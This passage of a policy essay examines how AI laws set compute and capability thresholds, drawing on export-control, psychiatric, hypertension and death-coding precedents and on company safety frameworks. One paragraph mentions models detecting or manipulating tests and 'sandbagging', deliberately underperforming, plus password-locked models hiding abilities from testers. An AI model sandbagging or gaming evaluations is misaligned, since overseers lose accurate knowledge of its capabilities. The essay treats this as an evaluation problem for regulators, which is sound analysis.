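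Within two years, desktop computers were passing that level, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a machine the government treated as a supercomputer. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit to 6,500, then 12,500, 28,000, 85,000 and finally, in January 2002, 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original figure. A 20,000 MTOPS computer was still as useful for designing weapons as before, but it had become so common that controlling it achieved little, so officials raised the limit to stay ahead of what anyone could buy.

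Eventually the measure itself became inadequate, as the threshold had. Buyers could link ordinary processors into a cluster as powerful as a controlled machine, and the MTOPS formula gave high scores to commercial servers that were poorly suited to heavy scientific work. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives more weight to the processors typical of specialised supercomputers. Officials later raised the new limit several times too.

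### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The two main AI thresholds date from late 2023, when President Biden's executive order used 10²⁶ in October and EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December. Both numbers make sense when compared with the models of the time, though neither text derives its number from a level of danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra with 5.0 × 10²⁵. The EU threshold was therefore just below the strongest existing models, and the Commission said at the time that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so the order would give the government notice of the next generation of models.

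That generation arrived after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model above 10²⁶ in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is xAI's Grok-3, released that February. The Biden administration had used the 10²⁶ threshold again in January 2025 in export rules for AI, which its successor rescinded, and California put it into SB 53 that September. The threshold covered no existing model in 2023 but now covers a growing number, and like the 500-employee rule, it has outlasted the circumstances that made it reasonable.

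### The case for and against compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives one of the fullest defences of compute as a legal criterion. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or because more people rely on them. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute will usually get a weaker model. A data-centre operator can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold automatically spares small companies.

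They want to use compute only as a first filter, to determine which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. A law may also require precautionary safeguards for models above the threshold if it lets developers drop them once they prove unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler answer a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker, who questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the modest job such thresholds have in actual laws. They also concede a good deal. On estimates they cite, improvements made after the main training run can raise ability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while the fine-tuning involved usually takes only about 1 percent of the original compute. (Whether that 1 percent belongs in the total is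 a matter for the counting rules.)

Later events have strengthened the critics' case. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The drop may have been temporary, since Epoch's analysts expected GPT-6 to reverse it. Even so, a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5. This resembles the second failure of MTOPS, and changing the threshold's value cannot fix it.

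The first-filter argument still holds, but only for laws that use compute as a first filter. The EU AI Act does, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but the American statutes have no such provision. When duties are light, wrongly including a harmless model does less harm than missing a dangerous one, because the harmless model's developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. This argues for a low threshold, which becomes harder to justify as duties become heavier.

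### How many models the lines will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected that the total computing available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90 percent of training compute. The table gives the medians from 1,000 simulations, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

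| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Its counts are stable, but they can't be compared directly with 165 and 81 because they cover only one year's new models, while the other columns add up all years. On the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10²⁵ during 2028 and about 34 would pass 10²⁶, compared with 15 under the moving threshold. These differences are still large, but much smaller than those in the table.

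The stability is also partly an assumption, because the number of models close to the largest one will stay about the same only if models keep spreading out below it as they did in the past. The actual counts were less steady, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. An agency staffed for the 2020 caseload would have been badly stretched in 2021. Kumar and Manning checked their method against those four years, and every observed count fell within its interval. But they had fitted the method to data that included the same years, so the check is good evidence that it describes the past and weaker evidence that it predicts the future.

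A month later, Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for near the start of 2027 is close to Epoch's 30, but both forecasts draw on Epoch's database of notable models and so share its gaps. Neither forecast is a count of regulated models, because some developers will not offer their models in the EU or the United States, and some companies may acquire duties by modifying a model that somebody else trained.

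Actual counts are hard to find. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵, plus 22 that it thinks are probably below that level but cannot rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, and 33 fits reasonably between Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Only two of the listed models have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch calls its estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4, speculative.

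Most of the list is uncertain in the same way. Epoch rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers compute from test scores. When this method was tried on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that Epoch puts at 2 × 10²⁵ could easily be below the European threshold. Developers know their own figures, so a regulator that requires notification can count the models above a threshold far more accurately than outsiders can. It should publish the count, because nobody can judge whether a threshold needs to move without knowing how many models are above it.

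### One threshold, two directions

The small-business agency had to choose whether its limits should represent constant purchasing power or a roughly constant number of staff. Either choice raised the limits, but for AI the equivalent choice determines whether the compute threshold rises or falls.

Suppose developers need three times less compute each year to reach a given ability, because their methods improve, and that the largest training runs grow 4-fold a year. A legislator sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and comes back two years later. If the law is meant to cover every model with the ability that 10²⁵ used to buy, the threshold has to fall:

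10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴.

If the law is meant to cover the leading models of the day, the threshold has to rise:

10²⁵ × 4² = 1.6 × 10²⁶.

The second answer is 144 times the first. In general, if the yearly rates are *a* and *g*, the two answers differ by a factor of (*a* × *g*)ᵗ after *t* years. A threshold left at 10²⁵ lies between them. Over time, it misses more models that are as capable as those it was meant to cover, and it includes more models that are no longer near the frontier.

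Current estimates make the gap wider. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. A third possible aim, then, is to hold constant what a developer must spend to reach the threshold.

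The rate for ability is much less certain. The 3-fold figure comes from research by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two other estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and includes gains from post-training. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

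| What the law holds constant | Yearly change | 10²⁵ after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (Gundlach) | Compute needed falls 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Ability (Ho and colleagues) | Compute needed falls 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ability (MIRI, low end) | Compute needed falls 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Ability (MIRI, high end) | Compute needed falls 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Cost of the chips (Epoch AI) | Computing per dollar rises 1.49-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
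| Rank (Epoch AI) | Largest runs grow 5-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The ability estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out the compute developers save by using better data. MIRI's comes closest to answering a regulator's question of how little compute somebody now needs to match an existing ability. But it covers only two or three years, and it picks out the most favourable cases by following the model that needs the least compute at each level.

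Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, and found that much of the remainder depends on scale. A rate measured on the largest models would then be wrong for smaller ones, and lowering the threshold to track a given level of ability brings it closer to those smaller models.

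### Fixed, indexed, relative and reviewed thresholds

Legislators can leave a threshold unchanged, tie it to an index, define it relative to the largest training run, or have someone review it. The size standards include an example of each.

| Design | Advantage | Weakness | Counterpart in the size standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Developers know the line years ahead | Its meaning changes as technology does | 500 employees, in use since 1953 |
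| Indexed | Moves without a new decision | A wrong rate compounds every year | Inflation adjustment |
| Relative | Keeps the caseload fairly steady | A developer's status depends on its rivals | Comparison with other industries, under the 2024 method |
| Reviewed | Can weigh several reasons at once | Slow, and prone to move one way only | The five-yearly review |

Indexing suits inflation because official statisticians publish a price index and prices usually change by a few percent a year. AI has no official index, and its rates of change are much larger. The small-business agency's two candidate indexes took 72 years to diverge by a factor of three, whereas the 3-fold and 16-fold estimates of how fast compute requirements fall differ by a factor of five after one year.

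Even indexing the threshold to the better-measured growth rate would have left no publicly known model in the category. If the EU had indexed 10²⁵ to 5-fold annual growth from December 2023, the threshold would now be 1.25 × 10²⁷. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies may well have done larger runs that they have not disclosed.

A relative threshold avoids forecasting but needs a reliable compute figure for the largest training run, which a competitor may keep secret. In the version that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator fixes the reference point in advance. A model trained in the next three months is covered if it uses at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model that existed when the period began. A developer can then work out whether its model will be covered before training starts, at least for a short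 run.

The deeper problem with a relative threshold is that a model's status depends on other developers' models. The small-business agency is abandoning its old method partly for a similar reason. That method compared each industry with a group of others, so an industry whose own figures supported a higher limit could get a recommendation for a lower one because the rest had grown faster. In the same way, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would drop out of a relative category as soon as a rival trained one with 4 × 10²⁶, although its abilities had not changed. Judging rank only once would prevent this. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) does this by giving its "frontier" label to any model that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Such a rule still would not cover a later model of equal ability trained with less compute.

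Only review can take account of everything that should affect the threshold. Heim and Koessler's reasons for lowering it include more efficient training. Their reasons for raising it include evidence that the models it covers are fairly harmless, and the arrival of smaller companies that would find the duties a heavy burden. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack. No formula combines these factors. In 1953 a congressional committee reached a similar view about defining small business, noting the "impossibility of attempting to write into law a rigid definition", and Congress left the numbers to the agency. The EU has taken this course by letting the Commission amend its threshold.

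The agency's record shows the danger of relying on review alone. It had the data, a published method and a legal duty to review its limits every five years, and it explained its reasons each time it declined to lower one, yet it has hardly ever lowered any. A law whose compute threshold must fall as the same ability takes less compute to reach would depend on the same kind of decision. A legislature could instead make the calculated reduction take effect by default, so that the regulator would have to act to stop it.

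Much of the difficulty comes from using one threshold for two purposes. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year and the largest runs grow 5-fold, the threshold that holds ability constant and the one that holds rank constant are a factor of 225 apart after two years, and no threshold between them serves either purpose. The small-business agency has often used separate limits for separate programmes. In 1959, it set limits of 250, 500 and 1,000 employees for its loans to manufacturers while keeping 500 for federal contracts. An AI law could likewise require notification and basic tests above a lower threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient, and impose expensive duties above a higher threshold that rises with the largest runs.

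The lower threshold could not keep falling for long. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, and at MIRI's slower rate the threshold would pass that level in less than two years. A regulator would have to sort models by what they can do long before the threshold fell to the amount of compute used in a university project.

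## Setting a capability threshold

A rule that classifies models by what they can do resembles a medical diagnosis. Someone has to choose a test and decide which result counts as positive, and different assessors should reach the same answer about the same model. Psychiatrists have measured how often assessors disagree, and heart specialists have seen the effects of moving a cut-off.

### Whether two psychiatrists agree

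Most psychiatric diagnoses have no blood test or scan, so they depend on a clinician's judgement. Around 1970, a joint American and British project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes how later manuals set explicit criteria in response. A diagnosis of major depression, for example, requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks.

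The American Psychiatric Association publishes the main American diagnostic manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the association tested some of its criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, between four hours and two weeks apart, and neither knew the other's conclusions. They conducted the interviews as they would in ordinary practice, without a script.

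The association reported agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30. If they assigned the diagnosis at random, they would still agree on about 58 patients, mostly those whom neither called depressed. Now suppose they agree on 70, diagnosing depression in 15 and not in the other 55. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. Although they agree on 70 percent of patients, when one clinician diagnoses depression, the other does so only half the time.

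Major depression had a kappa of 0.28 in the real trials, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports as "questionable". Across the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, kappa ranged from 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, to about zero for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression. The association rated agreement very good for five diagnoses, good for nine, questionable for six and unacceptable for three. The proposed diagnosis did not become official, but major depression stayed in the manual with nearly the same criteria.

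Critics pointed out that earlier editions had scored higher in their own trials. The statisticians for the new trials replied that those earlier trials had used more carefully selected patients or specially trained interviewers. Before the results came out, the statisticians had also written that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable, which the critics saw as lowering the standard in advance.

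Explicit criteria did not guarantee agreement, even for one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. But the association measured and published the disagreement, which nobody has done on this scale for AI capability thresholds.

### Moving the line for blood pressure

Blood pressure is much easier to measure than depression, so the argument over how to define hypertension is mostly about the cut-off. American doctors used to diagnose hypertension at 140 over 90. In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cut-off to 130 over 80.

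In *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, Muntner and colleagues applied both definitions to the same national survey from 2011–2014. The share of American adults with hypertension was 31.9 percent under the old definition and 45.6 percent under the new one. The new definition added about 31 million people whose blood pressure had not changed.

Recommended treatment changed far less than the diagnosis. The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended medication rose from 34.3 to 36.2 percent. The older guideline already recommended drugs for some people below its main cut-off, such as those with diabetes. In the new range, the 2017 guideline reserves drugs mainly for people with cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it, and advises the rest to change their diet and exercise.

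The effect of the same change varied between countries because they had different numbers of people just below the old line. *Changes in the prevalence of measures associated with hypertension among Iranian adults* compares a 1.4-fold increase in the United States with 1.6-fold in South Korea and 1.9-fold in southwest China. One Iranian study found an increase from 12.6 to 42.7 percent. In a much larger Iranian sample, *Prevalence, awareness, treatment, and control of hypertension* found that the newly diagnosed were mainly young men with few other risk factors, and about 31 percent of the newly diagnosed qualified for drugs.

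Supporters of the change relied heavily on SPRINT, an American trial of more than 9,000 people at raised cardiovascular risk. Patients whose doctors aimed for a first number below 120 had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events than those with a target below 140. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the guideline, objecting that it gave too much weight to this one trial and that most of its recommendations were not based on a systematic review. European specialists kept the threshold at 140 over 90 the following year.

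Part of the dispute was about measurement. A cut-off means little unless people know how carefully the measurements behind it were taken. In SPRINT, patients rested for five minutes before an automated device took three readings, often with no staff in the room. Hurried readings in an ordinary clinic tend to be higher, so a patient who measured 130 in the trial might measure well above that there.

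The risk from blood pressure rises gradually, with no jump at 130 or 140, so the choice between those thresholds depends on how much harm the label and the treatment do compared with the strokes they prevent. Setting an AI capability threshold involves the same kind of tradeoff, with much less evidence about either side.

### The EU's comparison with the most advanced models

The EU AI Act uses training compute to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition depends on how other models perform, whereas doctors diagnose hypertension against a set blood pressure level.

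Like a relative compute threshold, this comparison keeps the category small, but a model can drop out of it when rivals improve, even if the model can still help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The definition suits concerns about undiscovered abilities in the newest models much better than concerns about one known ability.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees the moving comparison as a strength. She wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it regularly. She also wants the category to stay limited to relatively few models. These aims conflict once many ordinary models have a dangerous capability, because a regulator would then have to choose between keeping the category small and covering every model with that capability.

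For models that the Commission places in the category by its own decision, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
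- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion in the annex measures a model's ability directly. The first three describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how widely people use it. The annex gives no weights or minimum scores, so two officials could read the same file and disagree without either making a mistake. Psychiatric manuals had a similar weakness before they adopted explicit symptom counts.

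American law has even less of a capability test, since the state statutes rely on compute and the June 2026 executive order gives developers no cut-off to check their models against.

### The levels in company frameworks

The most detailed capability thresholds are in policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. The table lists some of the thresholds from three of these policies. A "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

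| Company | Threshold | Ability | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve existing safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Could replace all the company's researchers, or the pace of AI progress doubles because of AI | Security research, monitoring of internal AI work, risk reports with outside review |
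| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with major cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case before outside release |
| Google DeepMind | Machine-learning automation level 1 | Could fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost | Safety case for high-risk internal use too |
| OpenAI | High | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
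| OpenAI | Critical | Could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |

The first four rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). OpenAI defines High and Critical in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and sets out what each requires in its *Preparedness Framework*.

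Each threshold describes a kind of harm or work, and none gives a test score. The companies decide separately which tests to use and what the results mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's document does not detail its capability tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

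The companies also don't all set thresholds for the same dangers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic's policy has none, so a model's cyberattack capabilities could cross a threshold at two of the companies but not at the third. A law that only required each developer to follow its own framework would preserve this inconsistency.

Google DeepMind comes closest to separating the test from the threshold. For each "critical capability level", it sets an "alert threshold" on the tests, which a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. In April 2026 it also added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant but less severe harm and bring proportionately lighter measures. This tiered approach works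 like the blood-pressure guideline, under which doctors diagnose many people and prescribe drugs to fewer.

### How one threshold changed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023. The policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed the most. The table compares the May 2025 version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.4.

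| Element | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work replaced | All the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher (lower level) | None named | All research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost |
| Pace of progress | "Dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling (upper level) | Two years of progress in one | Double the rate of progress in overall capabilities |
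| Baseline | No dates in the threshold itself | 2018–2024 | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |
| Cause | Models | A model | AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely |
| Evidence | The company's assessment of a model | A determination about what a model could do | What the company observes or expects |

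The February revision removed the lower of two thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" showing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new version only recommends that the industry as a whole make a similar argument, and it drops an implied promise to pause if risks became too high.

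The timing looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company removed the level. It had made a similar change in 2024, when it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint", because it no longer thought the ability called for stricter safeguards.

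Anthropic gave two main reasons for the February rewrite. A developer that holds back alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and a company has an incentive to deny crossing a threshold if doing so would trigger very costly measures or a pause. Williams and Freund find the first argument persuasive, and their view of the rewrite became more positive as they studied it. They remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

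Version 3.1 later clarified that "two years in one" referred to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 gives an example in which normal progress multiplies compute by 3 and efficiency by 3 in a year, a 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

The July revision settled a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it by as much, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes the move from simple statements to more detailed ones under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal".

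Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model meets it if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The new threshold is stricter in that it requires less harm, but probably looser in that it requires more ability. The only explanation in Anthropic's changelog is that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern".

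### One threshold, several assessors

In the autumn of 2026, several assessors applied Anthropic's research threshold to much the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed the company's first risk report, from February, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

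According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

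METR also published a broader assessment of Anthropic in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as finding that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The cut-off of 2 is in the middle of that range, so the measurement cannot establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same assessment that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project.

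Anthropic's documents differed too. Its test report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the company does not think this model meets the threshold, though it calls that judgement uncertain. The next day, a filing for its planned share sale said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction. But a law that attached a duty to "a model that meets the threshold" would not specify which statement counts.

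These assessments were not independent, because METR worked largely from Anthropic's data. Outsiders have even less evidence to work from. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

In a field trial for AI, two teams, each with full access, would separately test the same few dozen models. A regulator could then publish a kappa for each threshold. If a kappa were as low as 0.28, the regulator would know that the wording or the tests needed work before legal duties depended on them.

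Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's policy commits it to such a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals, so crossing the capability threshold does not by itself require a delay.

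### Worn-out tests and weak testing

A test for a dangerous ability is most useful while models fail it, because a model that cannot do the easier parts of a task probably cannot do the whole. Once models pass nearly all of the test, researchers call it saturated, and it can no longer distinguish a model just beyond the test's range from one far beyond it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are now saturated.

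When a model saturates the existing tests and nobody has built harder ones, assessors may be able to say only that they cannot rule out a capability, which is weaker than finding that the model has it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments.

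This is a good reason not to write a named test into a statute. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in 2024, partly because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It began to require an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. The drawback is that a developer can no longer look up in advance what would count as crossing it.

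Results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. The same model may fail a task when asked once and succeed when it can reason step by step, use tools or make many attempts, of which the testers keep the best. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. It also found that testing every three months had rushed its teams, and extended the interval to six months.

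The right amount of testing effort depends on who might misuse the model. Anthropic's first policy set it at 1 percent of compute. Since 2024 the company has aimed to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into that than Google does.

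A model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and OpenAI is studying "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. A low score is then weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

### Choosing the cut-off from the errors

Companies rarely publish error rates for their capability tests, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 have a dangerous ability. It can set a strict cut-off, which flags only high scores, or a low one. It can also start with the low cut-off and then give the flagged models a second, more expensive test.

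| Method | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Low cut-off | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| Low cut-off, then second test | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Moving from the strict cut-off to the low one catches 2 more dangerous models and wrongly flags 18 more harmless ones. That is worth doing if missing a dangerous model costs more than 9 times as much as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. More generally, if *M* is the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, the regulator should require safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

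*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability that a system has the capability reaches 1 percent. This makes "cannot rule out" a sensible standard for weapons that could kill millions.

The reliability of a flag also depends on how rare the ability is. If only 1 model in 100 had it, and the strict cut-off still caught 70 percent of dangerous models and flagged 10 percent of harmless ones, about 14 of every 15 flagged models would be harmless, and developers would soon learn to ignore the flag.

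The second test in the example cuts false alarms from 27 to 3 and wrongly clears only one dangerous model. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work in a similar way, since an alert leads to a closer assessment before safeguards. But a second test cannot catch a dangerous model that the first one missed. The first test should therefore be the more sensitive one, and testers should put serious effort into elicitation from the start.

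Drafters can partly control the burden of a false alarm through the duties they attach to the threshold. Light duties keep that burden small, which justifies a lower threshold, as it does for compute. They also weaken the incentive to deny that a model has crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's complaints about its old policy was that it created this incentive.

The harm from leaving a dangerous system below the threshold is much harder to estimate. Doctors can follow thousands of patients and count the strokes at each level of blood pressure, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI.

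Regulators can at least measure how often a test misses an ability. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase then try to elicit the ability. If they fail with 3 of 10 such models, the test misses about 30 percent of abilities hidden this way, and the regulator can put that figure in the table.

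## Writing the counting rules

Every threshold applies to a measured figure, so the number of cases in a category depends on its counting rules as much as on its definition. For example, when the United States switched to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) for deaths from 1999 onwards, one broadened rule made coders much less likely to record pneumonia as the cause of death, although the disease had not changed.

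### One cause from each death certificate

People often die with several illnesses, but the main mortality tables count each death only once, under its underlying cause. The World Health Organization defines this as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that caused a fatal injury. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how American coders find the underlying cause on a death certificate.

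In Part I of the death certificate, the doctor writes the chain of causes, starting with the condition that led directly to death and working backwards. The doctor might write bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet on line (a), the cirrhosis of the liver that caused it on line (b), and the hepatitis B that caused the cirrhosis on line (c). In Part II, the doctor adds conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain, such as diabetes.

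Coders begin with the ICD's "General Principle". They take the condition on the lowest line used in Part I, provided it could plausibly have caused everything above it. The patient in this example bled to death, but the condition on that line is hepatitis B, so coders count the death as one from viral hepatitis.

Doctors sometimes fill in the form incorrectly. Some write the chain in reverse order or continue it into Part II, and some give only "cardiac arrest", which occurs in almost every death and so does not identify the cause. The ICD has further rules that coders use to select a tentative cause from such certificates. Coders may then modify that cause based on the rest of the form, for example by replacing a general term with a more specific one.

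These rules can determine which cause of death is counted. Suppose the doctor writes stomach cancer on line (a) and breast cancer on line (b). Under ICD-9, coders chose breast cancer because it was on the lowest line. Under ICD-10, the order no longer matters, and neither organ is on the list of places to which cancers commonly spread, so coders assign the death to a category for multiple independent cancers. Coders using ICD-10 must also ignore cardiac arrest if the certificate gives a better-defined cause. That was the main reason the number of deaths attributed to heart disease fell by a net 8,841, or about 1.5 percent, when officials recoded a large sample of deaths from 1996.

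### How Rule 3 moved pneumonia deaths

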